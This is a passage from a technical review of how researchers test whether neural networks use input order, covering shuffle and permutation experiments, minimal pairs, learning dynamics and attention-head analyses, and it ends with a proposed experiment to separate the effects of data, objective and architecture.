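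*Decoding Naturalistic Speech from fMRI with Temporal Modeling and Multimodal Alignment* (Caris, Jalouzot and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on brain scans of three people listening to podcasts. Each input was a series of seven scans, about two seconds apart, and the model had to find the matching piece of speech among about 2,000 candidates. The score is the share of cases in which the model's first ten choices included the correct piece. The researchers retrained two models for each kind of shuffle.

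| Model | Original order | Change with one shared permutation | Change with a permutation for each example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense network | 33.7% | +0.33 points | −10.90 points |
| Convolutional network | 42.7% | −4.26 points | −18.46 points |

The dense network joins the seven scans into one long vector x and multiplies it by a weight matrix W. If P is the matrix that applies the shared permutation, the network can learn the weights WPᵀ instead, and

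(WPᵀ)(Px) = Wx.

It can therefore compensate fully for the permutation. The convolutional network can't, because it applies the same weights to each group of nearby scans and takes its output from the central position.

With a different permutation for each example, neither network could identify which scan came from which moment. Their scores fell to roughly 23% and 24%, below the 25.4% and 28.7% that the same designs reached with only the central scan. Much of the loss may therefore come from being unable to identify the central scan, rather than from losing the pattern of change over time. Caris and colleagues also kept each example's permutation fixed throughout training. Reshuffling on every pass, as Hessel and Schofield did with BERT, would have given the networks more chance to learn a rule that works for any order.

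The same distinction matters for a much larger result. In *Revisit Time Series Classification Benchmark*, Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2025) tested 112 datasets from the UCR archive, a standard collection for time series classification. For each dataset, they applied the same permutation to every training and test series and retrained two classifiers. Mini-Rocket looks for short patterns, while Catch-22 summarises a series in statistics that mostly depend on order. Zhang and colleagues ran each experiment five times, with a different permutation each time. They treated a dataset as unaffected unless its average accuracy fell by more than the sum of the standard deviations before and after permutation.

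By this rule, 38 datasets counted as unaffected with Mini-Rocket and 36 with Catch-22, about a third of the total in each case. The rule allows larger losses when results are noisier. If both standard deviations are three points, a loss of six points counts as no effect. Average accuracy stayed the same or rose on only 12 datasets for each classifier.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that temporal information contributes little to classification in these datasets. They attribute this to many of the series being aligned, so that the same position has the same meaning in each one. In the Strawberry dataset, for example, each series is a spectrum and each position is a wavelength. A classifier can treat the intensity at each wavelength like a column in a table, and a fixed permutation only rearranges the columns. Swelam, Küken and colleagues (2026) interpret the result in the same way in *Fifty-Two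 Shades of Pig*. They traced the origins of all 128 datasets in the archive and found that 49 are ordered by something other than time, such as wavelength or position along the outline of an object.

The result therefore doesn't show that a classifier could manage with only an unordered set of intensities. If the researchers had shuffled each spectrum in a different order, a classifier could no longer have matched intensities to wavelengths, and its accuracy might have fallen sharply.

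Duplicates may explain part of the stability. Swelam and colleagues found that 17 datasets contain at least one test series identical to a training series. In PowerCons, 67 of the 180 test series have such a duplicate. Two identical series remain identical after the same permutation, so a classifier can still recognise a series it has memorised.

Zhang and colleagues also devised a test that preserves order but disrupts alignment. They added smooth random noise to both ends of each series, varying the amount at each end so that the original measurements started at a different place in each example. Methods that depend on fixed positions did much worse on this version of the archive, while some that had ranked lower on the original did well.

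### Blocks, halves and reversals

Shuffles also differ in how much local order they preserve. Shuffling whole words leaves the pieces of each word in order, and some shuffles of DNA preserve the counts of short runs of bases. Moving large blocks keeps even more of the original order, but it doesn't necessarily have a smaller effect on the model.

In *From Images to Signals* (2025), one classifier identified spoken digits with about 96% accuracy from the original recordings. Shuffling half of each recording reduced accuracy to 84.4%, and shuffling the whole recording reduced it to 48.5%. Exchanging the first and second halves reduced it to 17.2%, even though this separates only one pair of neighbouring measurements. On a set of gestures, accuracy was 17.1% after a complete shuffle and 0.9% after exchanging the halves. The classifier evidently depended on where in the recording each pattern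 occurred. The near-zero accuracy also suggests that gestures with exchanged halves resembled those of other classes, whereas completely shuffled gestures resembled no particular class.

Reversing a sequence keeps all neighbours together but swaps their order. Reversal is a fixed permutation, so applying it to both training and test data removes no information. Reversing only the test inputs is most informative when the result is still plausible and has a different correct label, as when a video of someone opening a door becomes a video of someone closing it. A reversed English sentence is usually ungrammatical, so it makes a less informative test.

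In *Large Language Models Surpass Domain-Specific Architectures for Cardiotocography*, Wong, Shankar and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict adverse pregnancy outcomes from fetal heart-rate recordings of up to 20 minutes. They kept the training recordings in order and shuffled ten-second blocks only in the test recordings.

| Model | AUC, original order | AUC, shuffled blocks | Relative fall |
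|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional encoder | 0.833 | 0.816 | 2.0% |
| Llama-8B, reading the measurements as text | 0.849 | 0.813 | 4.2% |
| 1D SE-ResNet, designed for these recordings | 0.824 | 0.675 | 18.1% |
| Llama-1B, fed by a pretrained encoder of the small convolutional type | 0.834 | 0.664 | 20.4% |

Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, so when the blocks were shuffled, the small encoder kept about 95% of its advantage over guessing and the SE-ResNet kept about 54%. The small encoder did almost as well on shuffled recordings as the SE-ResNet did on ordered ones, so most of the information that the SE-ResNet used must have been available without the order of the blocks. The SE-ResNet's drop therefore doesn't show that the label depends heavily on that order. Adding Llama-1B made the encoder far more sensitive to shuffling but raised its AUC on ordered recordings by only 0.001.

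Wong and colleagues warn that shuffling may have disrupted other statistical properties of the recordings, so they can't attribute the whole loss to order. The shuffle creates up to 119 new joins between blocks, where the heart rate may jump abruptly. The researchers also masked random parts of the recordings, and their description leaves unclear whether the reported losses include the effect of masking. Retraining on shuffled blocks would show how much of the loss comes from unfamiliar features such as these jumps.

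### How much information different shuffles remove from text

*What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?* (O'Connor and Andreas, 2021) compared shuffles by retraining a language model for each one. The models used the GPT-2 design and learned to predict the next token in Wikipedia articles. They received an altered passage of 512 tokens, followed by unaltered text up to the token they had to predict, so each prediction could draw on both.

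The researchers measured how much of the benefit of the earlier passage each change removed:

share lost = (L_altered − L_full) / (L_none − L_full).

L is the average prediction error, measured as −log p(correct token). L_full is the error with the original passage, L_altered the error with the altered passage, and L_none the error without the passage. The share is 0 if the change removes nothing the model can use and 1 if the altered passage helps the model no more than having no passage.

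| Change to the earlier passage | Share lost in the next 256 tokens | Share lost in the 256 tokens after that |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle all words | 41% | 84% |
| Divide into three-word groups and shuffle the groups | 31% | 50% |
| Shuffle three-word groups within each sentence | 16% | 35% |
| Shuffle the words within each three-word group | 14% | 41% |
| Shuffle whole sentences | 17% | 14% |
| Replace with the 512 tokens before it | 55% | 69% |

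At the longer distance, shuffling every word removed six times as much usable information as shuffling sentences. Shuffling every word destroys grammar and also mixes words from different sentences, which removes information about which words occurred together. In the last row, earlier text from the same article was a poor substitute for the passage, which suggests that the passage gave the models more than a general topic.

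These percentages are shares of a small total benefit, since increasing the context from 256 to 768 tokens reduced perplexity by only about 4%. The paper's abstract lists shuffling words within sentences among the changes that remove less than 15% of the usable information, but a complete shuffle within sentences removed 55% at the longer distance. Because the task was to predict the next word, the results don't show how much order information a model would need to label a whole article.

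### Unfamiliar inputs

O'Connor and Andreas also compared retraining with changing the text only at test time. When they deleted everything except nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, a retrained model made slightly better predictions at the longer distance than one trained on the full passage. The researchers suspect that the shorter text reduced overfitting. Similar deletions made predictions substantially worse when applied only at test time. The remaining words still contained the useful information, but the model had not been trained on text in that form.

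A drop in accuracy after shuffling shows that the trained model is sensitive to order, but not that the label depends on it. Suppose a review's label depends only on which words it contains, but the model has learned to recognise "thrilling" best when it follows a noun and a verb. Shuffling may stop the model from recognising the word properly, even though the word is still there.

Adding shuffled examples to the training data would make such inputs familiar, but it would also change the model, so the test would no longer measure the original. A better way to judge the original model is to use several kinds of rearrangement, including some that look natural, such as swapping two nouns that could each fill the other's role.

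A related problem arises when inputs have several parts. Shuffling a video's frames but not its speech also separates what people say from what they are doing. *VIRA-Bench* (2026), a test of understanding tutoring videos, therefore includes a version that keeps frames and their speech together during shuffling. On questions about how a tutor intervened, how the student responded and what followed, Gemini 3 Flash still lost 21.5 points of accuracy and Qwen3.6-Plus lost 19.7. On another group of questions, they lost only 6.9 and 0.6 points. The mismatch between speech and images therefore can't explain the main result.

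### Models that recover the order

A model can also give the same answer after shuffling because it has worked out the original order. Malkin, Lanka and colleagues found in *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (2021) that rearranging the words of a sentence rarely produces another sentence with a substantially different meaning, so a capable language model might reconstruct a scrambled question and answer it normally. Its answer would not change in the permutation test, even though the model had used order.

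*How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* introduces OrderProbe, a benchmark that measures how often models can restore scrambled expressions to their original order. It contains 3,543 fixed four-character expressions in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The researchers gave twelve models all 23 wrong arrangements of each expression. A model that guessed at random among the other 23 orders would be right about 4% of the time.

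Without written reasoning, the best model recovered 31.1% of the expressions. When the researchers asked for a line of reasoning first, DeepSeek-V3.2 improved from 20.1% to 62.2%, but one smaller model got worse. Human participants recovered between 46.5% and 88.6%, depending on the writing system. The models averaged 25.2% for simplified Chinese and 5.7% for Korean, whose written syllables carry less meaning on their own than Chinese characters. The researchers tested models available between October 2025 and January 2026, so current models may do better.

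At these rates, a model whose answer stays the same may have restored the order, but this can't be assumed. The rates also don't transfer directly to sentences. A sentence of ten words has far more possible arrangements than a four-character expression, but grammar excludes most of them. Researchers can check whether a model has restored the order by asking it to write out the restored input, preferably after it answers, so that the request doesn't prompt it to reconstruct the text.

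In other kinds of data, the elements themselves may reveal when they occurred. *TerraFlow* (2026) describes a model for series of satellite images and reports tests with shuffled timestamps. Its developers interpret the results as evidence that the model can infer timing from the images. This is plausible for identifying crops, since fields change visibly during the growing season. But accuracy could also stay stable if the model never uses the order of the images. A probe that predicts each image's date from the model's vectors would help distinguish these explanations.

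### Length and other information that shuffling preserves

Shuffling a sequence does not change its length, and a classifier can rely on length completely. In *Assessing the Impact of Sequence Length Learning on Classification Tasks*, Baillargeon and Lamontagne (2023) trained RoBERTa on Yelp reviews after removing all the short negative reviews and long positive ones, with the boundary at 127 tokens. The model scored 100% on test reviews with the same pattern and 0% on short negative and long positive reviews. Without the removal, the scores were 98.0% and 97.1%, respectively.

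The same happened with Amazon reviews and QNLI. On MultiNLI, which has three labels, the score was 100% when lengths followed the training pattern and 13.3% when they did not. The effect was also strong when text lengths in the two classes partly overlapped. With 50% overlap in the Yelp data, accuracy was 99% on reviews that followed the pattern and 43% on those that reversed it.

If a model classifies reviews mostly by their length, shuffling the words would probably leave most of its answers unchanged. A researcher might then wrongly conclude that the model was relying on vocabulary. A bag-of-words representation includes length, because the word counts add up to it, but an average of word vectors doesn't include it directly. A baseline that receives only the length, together with test examples of equal length, can reveal this shortcut.

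Removing the input is another useful control. In *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?*, Sadhu and Cooper (2026) tested models on ordered frames, shuffled frames and no frames. Further training raised one model's accuracy with no frames from 17.1% to 27.6%. Part of a gain in the score on ordered frames can therefore come from question wording, answer format or a preference for certain options.

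### Changes that cancel out and samples that are too small

Accuracy can stay the same while many answers change. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly with ordered inputs and 60 with shuffled inputs. It may have given the same answers both times, or it may have lost 20 correct answers and gained 20 others. For n questions, with b correct only in the original order and c correct only after shuffling,

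net change = (b − c) / n, while share changed = (b + c) / n.

The second quantity misses cases where a model replaces one wrong answer with another, so it is best to compare the answers too.

Sadhu and Cooper used paired comparisons to estimate how much ordered frames helped. They scored each answer 1 if correct and 0 if not. For each question, they subtracted the score with shuffled frames from the score with ordered frames, then averaged the differences. To estimate uncertainty, they repeatedly resampled whole videos rather than single questions, because questions about the same video aren't independent. In 38 of 41 such comparisons, the 95% interval included zero.

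Order may still have made a difference. Half of the intervals were more than 10 points wide, and many were compatible with a noticeable gain or loss. The three that excluded zero are weak evidence of an effect, because about two of the 41 would exclude zero by chance if order never mattered.

The number of questions needed can be large. Suppose 30 of 105 answers change between correct and incorrect, half in each direction. The standard error of the net change is roughly

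√30 / 105 = 5.2 percentage points,

which gives a 95% interval of about ±10 points. If the same share of answers changed in a larger test, narrowing the interval to ±2 points would take about 2,700 independent questions. To support a claim that shuffling has no important effect, researchers should decide in advance how large a change would matter, then check that the whole interval lies within that limit.

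A measure can also fail to show a loss because it is too easy. *Beyond Mean Frametime* (2026) uses the timing of displayed frames to distinguish ten groups of virtual-reality headsets. In the larger of two datasets, statistical tests could distinguish all 45 pairs of groups both before and after shuffling, but a measure of overall separation fell from 0.313 to 0.247. In the other dataset, where the pairs were harder to distinguish, the number of distinguishable pairs fell from 41 to 29.

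Stable answers can also be poor. In OrderProbe, the quality of models' explanations varied least between arrangements for Korean expressions, even though the models recovered the original order of these expressions least often. The researchers suggest that the models often fell back on the same generic explanation.

### Tests in which only order gives the answer

Minimal pairs avoid many of these problems. Both inputs contain the same tokens in different orders, so a model can't use length to tell them apart, and both can be well formed, so failure is hard to attribute to unfamiliar text.

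*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) applies a similar idea to brackets. A model might learn to accept any sequence with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, or only those in which the brackets are properly nested. The sequence )( has one of each but isn't properly nested. On a test containing only sequences of this kind, a model that counts brackets scores 0% and one that checks nesting scores 100%. A model that rejected everything would also score 100%, so interpreting the score also requires results for properly nested sequences such as (()).

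For video, Sadhu and Cooper recommend examples that show the same content in two plausible orders, with a different correct answer for each. Both orders must be plausible because a model could reject a film of a broken glass reassembling itself without comparing it with the question. Another option is to remove the decisive events from a video, but this tests whether a model needs those events rather than their order.

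Success on minimal pairs shows that a model can use order, but not how often it does so on ordinary data. A model may fail because it misses the difference in order, or because it detects the difference but misunderstands the task. Researchers therefore need to check that their procedure can detect reliance on order when it exists.

*Generating Causal Temporal Interaction Graphs for Counterfactual Validation of Temporal Link Prediction* (2026) tests whether models that predict future connections in a network are sensitive to the order of events. The researchers generated sequences from a known causal model, so they knew how earlier events affected later ones and could measure how far shuffling departed from the true process. They tested each model on ten shuffled versions. TGN did consistently worse on these than on the original data, but JODIE failed the test. Because TGN responded as expected,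 JODIE's failure is unlikely to mean that the test cannot detect sensitivity to order.

### A recommended procedure

No single shuffle can distinguish all the possible explanations, but a combination of tests can rule many of them out.

1. Measure what simple models can achieve with only the bag, only the length and no input at all.
2. Train the main model several times on ordered data and several times on shuffled data, using a new permutation for each example on every pass. Test both versions on ordered and shuffled inputs.
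3. Test the ordinary model with several kinds of rearrangement, including one that preserves local order. Use at least five to ten random permutations of each kind, and repeat some unchanged inputs to measure random variation.
4. Compare results example by example. Report how many answers changed in each direction, with an interval that accounts for related examples.
5. Add minimal pairs in which both orders are plausible and the correct labels are balanced.
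6. Run the same procedure on a task that is known to need order, such as checking nested brackets.
7. If the model's answers don't respond to order, use a controlled probe or retrain a small part of the model to find out whether its vectors contain the missing information.

The table shows how combinations of results bear on the three explanations for insensitivity to order.

| Pattern of results | What it supports | What remains uncertain |
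|---|---|---|
| Test-time shuffling changes little, and models retrained on shuffled data do as well as the original | The label does not need order in this dataset | The model may still represent order, and a better model might find information in it |
| Test-time shuffling changes little, the model fails minimal pairs, and controlled probes find no order | The model has not learned the structure that the minimal pairs require | Another probe might find it |
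| The model fails minimal pairs, but retraining a small part of it on other examples corrects the errors | The model represents order but does not use it for its answers | The retrained part may have learned some of the skill itself |
| Test-time shuffling does great damage, but retrained shuffling does little | The label hardly needs order, although the trained model is sensitive to it | The model may rely on order or may only be confused by unfamiliar inputs |
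| Both kinds of shuffling do great damage, and the model solves minimal pairs | None of the three: the label needs order and the model uses it | Local order may be enough |
| After retraining, a fixed permutation changes little but a new one for each example does great damage | The model relies on consistent positions more than on neighbours | Duplicates may also survive the fixed permutation |
| Accuracy is stable, but many more answers change than when the same input is repeated | The model responds to order, so it is not order-insensitive | The changes may have nothing to do with the label |
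| The interval includes both zero and a change large enough to matter | None of the three | A larger test is necessary |

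## Whether data, training objective or architecture makes encoders ignore order

An encoder that has access to order may still ignore it. Its training data may contain too few examples where order matters, its training objective may never penalise confusing two orderings of the same input, or its architecture may make order hard to use. A developer could address these causes by collecting more such examples, changing the loss or redesigning the attention layers, respectively. If the label doesn't depend on order, none of these changes is worth making.

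### Why training learns a rare order cue slowly

In the earlier dataset, the bag determines the label for 90% of inputs and the other 10% are balanced minimal pairs. We can code the label y as +1 or −1 and give a logistic classifier two features. The bag feature b equals y on the 90% and 0 on the minimal pairs. The order feature o equals y on the minimal pairs and 0 elsewhere. The classifier computes a score z = w₁b + w₂o, and training minimises the average of log(1 + e^(−yz)).

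Gradient descent increases each weight at a rate equal to the average, over all examples, of

y × feature / (1 + e^(yz)).

Both weights start at zero, so z = 0 and the denominator is 2. The product y × b is 1 on 90% of the examples and 0 on the rest, so the rate is 0.9/2 = 0.45. The rate for the order feature is 0.1/2 = 0.05, nine times lower, although the best classifier uses both features.

The gap lasts. If p is the share of examples on which a feature is active and t is the learning rate times the number of steps, each weight follows

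w + e^w − 1 = pt.

The order weight therefore takes nine times as long as the bag weight to reach any given value. By the time the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.90 on the ordinary examples, it gives only 0.62 on the minimal pairs.

Those low-confidence answers are still correct because the bag feature is neutral on the pairs here. In real data it seldom is. "Not bad, just long" and "not long, just bad" contain the same words, and those words make both look negative. Suppose b = −0.5 for both. The initial rates stay the same, because the two labels are opposite and their contributions to the bag weight cancel. But the favourable sentence now gets the score w₂ − 0.5w₁, which is negative until the order weight w₂ exceeds half the bag weight w₁. Until then, the classifier gets one sentence in each pair wrong and its accuracy is 95%, the highest possible for a model that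 sees only the bag.

Developers often stop training when accuracy on held-out examples stops rising. In this example, accuracy would stay at 95% for a long time before rising to 100%, and stopping during the plateau would leave a classifier that behaves like a bag of words. Scarce data can cause a problem that longer training doesn't fix. A construction that occurs in 1% of examples has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of being absent from a random sample of 100. If it is absent, the gradient on a feature that only this construction activates is always zero.

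More order-dependent examples would close the gap. If half of the dataset consisted of minimal pairs, both rates would start at 0.25. This calculation assumes plain gradient descent. Adam, the usual optimiser for transformers, scales each weight's steps by the size of its recent gradients, which would remove much of the initial difference. But real networks have to build an order feature from position information instead of receiving one ready-made, and this probably takes longer than learning the weight of a word.

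### Simple statistics before interactions between words

Real networks also tend to learn simple statistics first. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) called this the distributional simplicity bias in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*. Their image classifiers first used means and covariances, and only later used statistics that involve more pixels at once.

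In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) tested this by editing images so that their means and covariances matched those of another class. After about 1,000 training steps, one network assigned just over 40% of the edited images to that other class, compared with 10% expected by chance. The effect faded later in training.

They also proved a counterpart for text. Matching the frequencies of runs of one to k tokens, including runs with gaps, also matches the averages, covariances and higher moments of the token vectors up to order k. So a language model with the same bias should first learn how often each token occurs, then which token tends to follow which. They tested this on Pythia, a family of language models with copies saved throughout training, using artificial text in which tokens were drawn at random according to their frequency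 and artificial text in which each token depended only on the one before.

Both losses reached a low point within the first few hundred steps, with the loss on the random tokens getting there first. They then rose until about step 1,000, presumably because the models had begun to predict structure that the artificial text lacked. The losses later fell again, at least in the larger models, which apparently learned to infer a passage's statistics while processing it.

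In *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024) built simplified transformers that can capture dependencies among at most 3, 9 or 33 tokens, and used them to rewrite part of TinyStories, a collection of simple stories. They then trained an ordinary four-layer BERT-style network on the original stories and measured its loss on each rewritten set. The losses fell together until about step 6,000. The loss on the 3-token version hardly changed after step 10,000, the 9-token loss levelled off after step 30,000, and the 33-token loss was still falling at step 100,000.

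This is partly because the layers depend on each other. In a two-layer version of the simplified transformer, the gradient for the first layer is proportional to the weights of both layers, so it is close to zero when training starts from small weights. The second layer also receives the input directly, through a connection that skips the first, so it can start learning pairwise dependencies at once. When Rende and colleagues trained a three-layer version on artificial data with four-token dependencies, the last layer changed first and the first layer last.

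A later paper, *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025), adopts the same principle and illustrates it with a perceptron, a single artificial neuron. It provides no new evidence about language models.

These experiments support the claim that a network learns word counts before it learns anything that depends on several words jointly, which includes most uses of order. None of them isolates order, because an interaction is a dependence between several tokens and need not involve their arrangement. For example, a classifier could learn that "not" and "bad" together make a review less negative without using their order.

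These findings also concern when networks learn something, not whether they ever do. Pretraining is long enough for BERT and similar models to learn a lot about order, as shown by how badly they predicted missing words in scrambled text. Fine-tuning is a new, much shorter round of training, in which the models may again learn to use word counts first. Refinetti and colleagues found the bias even in networks already pretrained on a large image collection, so pretraining doesn't necessarily remove it.

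### A place-name encoder that barely learned character order

The clearest case of a training objective making an encoder ignore order comes from a search system for place names. *Symphonym* (Gadd, 2026) describes an encoder that turns names from 36 writing systems into vectors, placing names that sound alike, such as "København" and "Copenhagen", close together. The encoder's recurrent layer reads the characters in both directions, so its architecture gives it access to their order.

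Gadd took 319 names and compared each with a genuine variant, a random rearrangement of its letters and several other strings. The search system keeps a candidate if its similarity to the query is at least 0.7. With the first version of the encoder, the system kept nearly as many rearranged names as genuine variants.

| Measure | First version | After adding anagrams as negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine variants above the threshold | 83.7% | 85.0% |
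| Random anagrams above the threshold | 70.5% | 5.0% |
| Queries whose variant outranks its anagram | 74.6% | 95.0% |
| AUC for separating true from false matches | 0.9324 | 0.9270 |

Gadd attributes the failure to the training material. The encoder learned from triplets of a name, a match and a non-match, with the loss

max(0, d(name, match) − d(name, non-match) + 0.3),

where d is the distance between vectors. The non-matches were other real names, which nearly always contain different letters. Placing a name next to its anagram therefore cost nothing. Training also included deliberate typing errors, so that "Lodnon" would still match "London", and this taught the encoder to tolerate reordering.

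For the second version, Gadd added anagrams of each name as non-matches. Each anagram had to move at least half of the characters, so that no string could count as a typing error in one triplet and a non-match in another. The new encoder still accepted 98.4% of names with two neighbouring letters swapped, and it rejected every reversed name.

The second version also had a larger vocabulary and corrected pronunciations for Chinese names, so this was not a controlled experiment. Those two changes are unlikely to explain a fourteenfold drop in accepted anagrams, but they may have contributed to the slightly worse AUC. It is also unclear whether the encoder learned to compare letter order, because most anagrams of place names are hard to pronounce, and it could reject them by moving unpronounceable strings away from everything else. Real names with the same letters, such as Lima and Mali, would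 test whether it compares the order of two plausible names.

### Discarding motion to make prediction easier

The objective in Gadd's system made no use of order, but some objectives reward a model for discarding it. *Elucidating the Design Space of End-to-end Latent Representation Learning* (Zhao, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) studies robot controllers that learn partly by predicting future video frames. These controllers predict the vectors that their own encoder will produce for the frames, rather than the pixels. Because the encoder is still learning, training can lower the prediction error by improving the predictions or by making the vectors easier to predict.

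Zhao and colleagues show how this works in a simplified case. Suppose the vector for a frame combines a static part S, such as the background, with a moving part D that has weight α:

Zₜ = S + αDₜ.

A lazy predictor copies the current vector as its forecast. The static parts cancel, and the average error is

α² × average of ‖Dₜ₊₁ − Dₜ‖².

Setting α to zero removes the error completely. It also gives every frame of a video the same vector, so shuffling the frames can't change anything.

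Existing methods that stop encoders from giving all inputs the same vector don't block the shortcut, because a vector that records only the background still differs from one scene to another. The most successful of these methods in the study computes the targets with a slowly updated copy of the encoder. It kept the vectors diverse, but the share of their variation that came from change over time shrank quickly during pretraining.

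The researchers then changed the loss to weight differences between frames twice as heavily as what the frames have in common. Success on LIBERO-Plus, a set of simulated robot tasks with altered conditions, rose from 30.43% to 35.50%. Ignoring image regions that barely change raised it to 36.90%. The original encoder already captured some information about motion. A linear probe explained 76% of the variation in the speed of the robot's gripper arm on LIBERO-Plus before the changes and 78% after them.

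This shortcut requires a target that the model can alter. BERT predicts actual words and a supervised classifier predicts labels fixed in advance, so neither can make its task easier by changing the target. They can ignore order only where doing so barely increases their training loss.

### Positional and symbolic attention heads

Architecture determines what an attention head can do with order. In *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025) define two pure types of behaviour. A head is positional on an input if the score it gives each token depends only on the token's position, and symbolic if the score depends only on the token itself.

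A symbolic head produces the same output for every arrangement of the tokens before the last one. The reason is simple. When a token moves, its attention weight moves with it, so the head's output,

sum over tokens of weight(token) × value(token),

contains the same terms as before in a different order. Urrutia and colleagues prove this for a model with one layer and one head. It follows that such a model can't solve their index task, which asks for the symbol at a given place in a list. A positional head can solve that task, but a simple positional head can't find the entry that belongs to a given name.

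An attention head can be both positional and symbolic only if it gives every position the same score, in which case it averages the tokens. The researchers also prove that the closer a head comes to being both, the more even its attention must be.

Deeper models with a causal mask can recover order from the mask even if all their heads are symbolic, so the invariance result doesn't apply to them.

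In practice, large models have both positional and symbolic heads. Urrutia and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, lists of 256 people with their favourite colours and asked for one person's colour. Heads in the early layers tended to be positional and those in later layers symbolic. Gemma encodes position by rotating each pair of dimensions in the query and key vectors at a different speed. Fast rotation was associated with positional behaviour and slow rotation with symbolic behaviour, although at the fastest speeds some heads spread their attention evenly.

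The researchers also trained a one-head model with a single rotation speed. It could learn the index task only if the rotation was fast enough, and the name lookup only if the rotation was slow enough. So a poor design can prevent a small model from using order, whatever its data. In a model with many heads and speeds, training determines which of them matter.

### When little data favours position

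In *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model*, Cui, Behrens and colleagues (2024) describe a case where position is easier to learn than content, although the simplicity bias might suggest that content is always easier. They analysed one attention layer that learns to imitate a target mixing two kinds of attention, one that depends on the content of the tokens and one that follows a fixed pattern of positions. The model is simple enough that they could work out which solution has the lowest training loss as the number of examples n and the length of the token vectors d both grow.

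The best solution relies on position when the ratio n/d is below a critical value and on content when it is above. The switch is abrupt, and it needs more data when the positional part of the target is larger. With little data, the attention layer did worse on new examples than a linear layer that can use only positions, but with enough data it did better.

A likely reason is that the layer receives ready-made position vectors but has to estimate the relevant direction in content space from examples. When a language model is fine-tuned, content is instead easier to use, because pretraining has already produced word vectors that separate "thrilling" from "dull".

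In one example from the model, position accounts for 30% of the target, yet once the amount of training data exceeds the critical value, the learned weights no longer overlap with the position vectors at all. More data made this layer drop position because its single head could not represent both parts of the target well, so adding heads might have helped.

The analysis covers two-token sentences and shows where the loss is lowest, but not how training gets there. When Cui and colleagues ran gradient descent from random weights, it sometimes reached one solution, sometimes the other, and sometimes got stuck elsewhere.

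### Why language models tolerate moved words

Larger models seem to combine position and content by adding them. *Computation Mechanism Behind LLM Position Generalization* examined the scores that attention heads in Llama models compute before the softmax. A score could depend on distance and content in any tangled way, but a simple sum comes close:

score ≈ f(query, distance) + g(query, key).

The correlation between this sum and the actual scores was 0.959. Moving a word changes the first term but not the second, so a word that matters because of its meaning keeps most of its score after a short move. The pattern depends on features of the query and key vectors that randomly initialised models lack, so it comes from training and not from the architecture alone.

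The same paper moved words by up to five places in questions about scientific articles. Accuracy fell from 42.53% to 42.34% when 5% of the words moved and to 37.39% when half did. This tolerance fits the additive pattern, but the study didn't test whether the tolerance disappears without it. Moves of at most five places also leave each word close to its original neighbours, and the questions may not have depended much on exact order.

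### Forced Invalidation

If training never penalises a model for ignoring order, the obvious remedy is to add a penalty. *Towards preserving word order importance through Forced Invalidation* (Al-Negheimish, Madhyastha and Russo, 2023) adds a shuffled example for every ordinary one and gives all the shuffled examples an extra label, "invalid". Some shuffles move single words, and others move runs of two or three words. The model then trains as usual.

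BERT learned the new label almost perfectly, nearly meeting Pham and colleagues' goal of models that reject scrambled text. On MultiNLI, it flagged 99.2% of pairs with a fully shuffled premise and 94.5% of those with shuffled three-word runs, but only 1.4% of ordinary pairs. It also flagged nearly all shuffled examples from ANLI, which it had not trained on.

It would also be possible without a better understanding of order. Shuffled English contains many word pairs that rarely occur in normal text. A model could check for such pairs, answer "invalid" if it finds them, and otherwise classify by the bag of words as before. That model would pass a permutation test but still fail every well-formed minimal pair.

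HANS, a set of inference problems, gives some evidence against this explanation. Its sentences are all well formed, but the word overlap between them is misleading. For example, "the dog near the cats slept" contains the words "the cats slept" in a row but doesn't entail them. On problems of this type whose correct answer was "not entailed", BERT's accuracy rose from 0.58% to 38.14%, while accuracy on the entailed ones stayed above 99%. Averaged over the two answers, accuracy rose from 50% to 69%.

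The gain was much smaller where the misleading words form a complete clause, as in "if the cats slept, the dog left". Accuracy on the non-entailed problems rose only from 2.66% to 11.48%. On a third type, where the hypothesis reuses words from the premise in any order, accuracy on entailed problems dropped, so the model may have become less likely to predict entailment whenever words overlap. The gains would also mean less if some came from the model answering "invalid" without recognising that the conclusion doesn't follow.

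Forced Invalidation worked poorly on SWAG, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a scene. Shuffling the first sentence still had little effect on the answers. The researchers found that a model could choose the right ending 60% of the time without seeing that sentence, so it had little need to use it. They say they don't know how the method changes the model internally.

Training on minimal pairs whose two orders are equally natural is a safer remedy, because a model can't reject either order as unnatural. Fine-tuning CLIP on swapped captions only partly met this condition.

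### An experiment that would separate the causes

Existing evidence suggests that encoders ignore order mainly because of their data and training objectives. Classifiers built from the same pretrained networks depended heavily on order when judging grammar but barely when judging reviews, so the architecture can't have prevented them from using order. Architecture clearly matters when a model has no position information, as with the RoBERTa network whose developers removed its position embeddings.

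The effects of data and objective are harder to separate, because most remedies change both. Gadd's anagrams added new strings to the training data and new terms to the loss. A simple control would use the same anagrams as non-matches for unrelated names. If the encoder still matched names to their own anagrams, training on such strings would not be enough, and the improvement would have to come from comparing each name directly with its own anagram.

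A fuller experiment would use artificial sentences with known labels and vary three things independently:

- the share of minimal pairs in the training data, 10% or 50%, with the total number of examples fixed
- the loss, either on the labels alone or with an added penalty for giving both members of a pair nearly the same vector
- the attention layers, either one head with a single slow rotation or many heads with a range of speeds.

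That makes eight combinations, each of which needs several training runs. The test would use balanced minimal pairs built from constructions that never occurred in training, so that a model relying only on word counts or on detecting shuffled text could not score above 50%. Training should also continue long after overall accuracy levels off, because a model that learns order slowly may at first look the same as one that never learns it.

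If scarce data is the main cause, raising the share of minimal pairs should improve the test score under either loss. If the objective is the main cause, adding the penalty should help even with 10% minimal pairs, and adding more pairs without the penalty should help little. If architecture is the main cause, neither change should help the single slow head, and the model with many heads should succeed on the same data with the same loss. The causes may also interact. For instance, the penalty may work only in the larger model. Testing all eight combinations would reveal such interactions.

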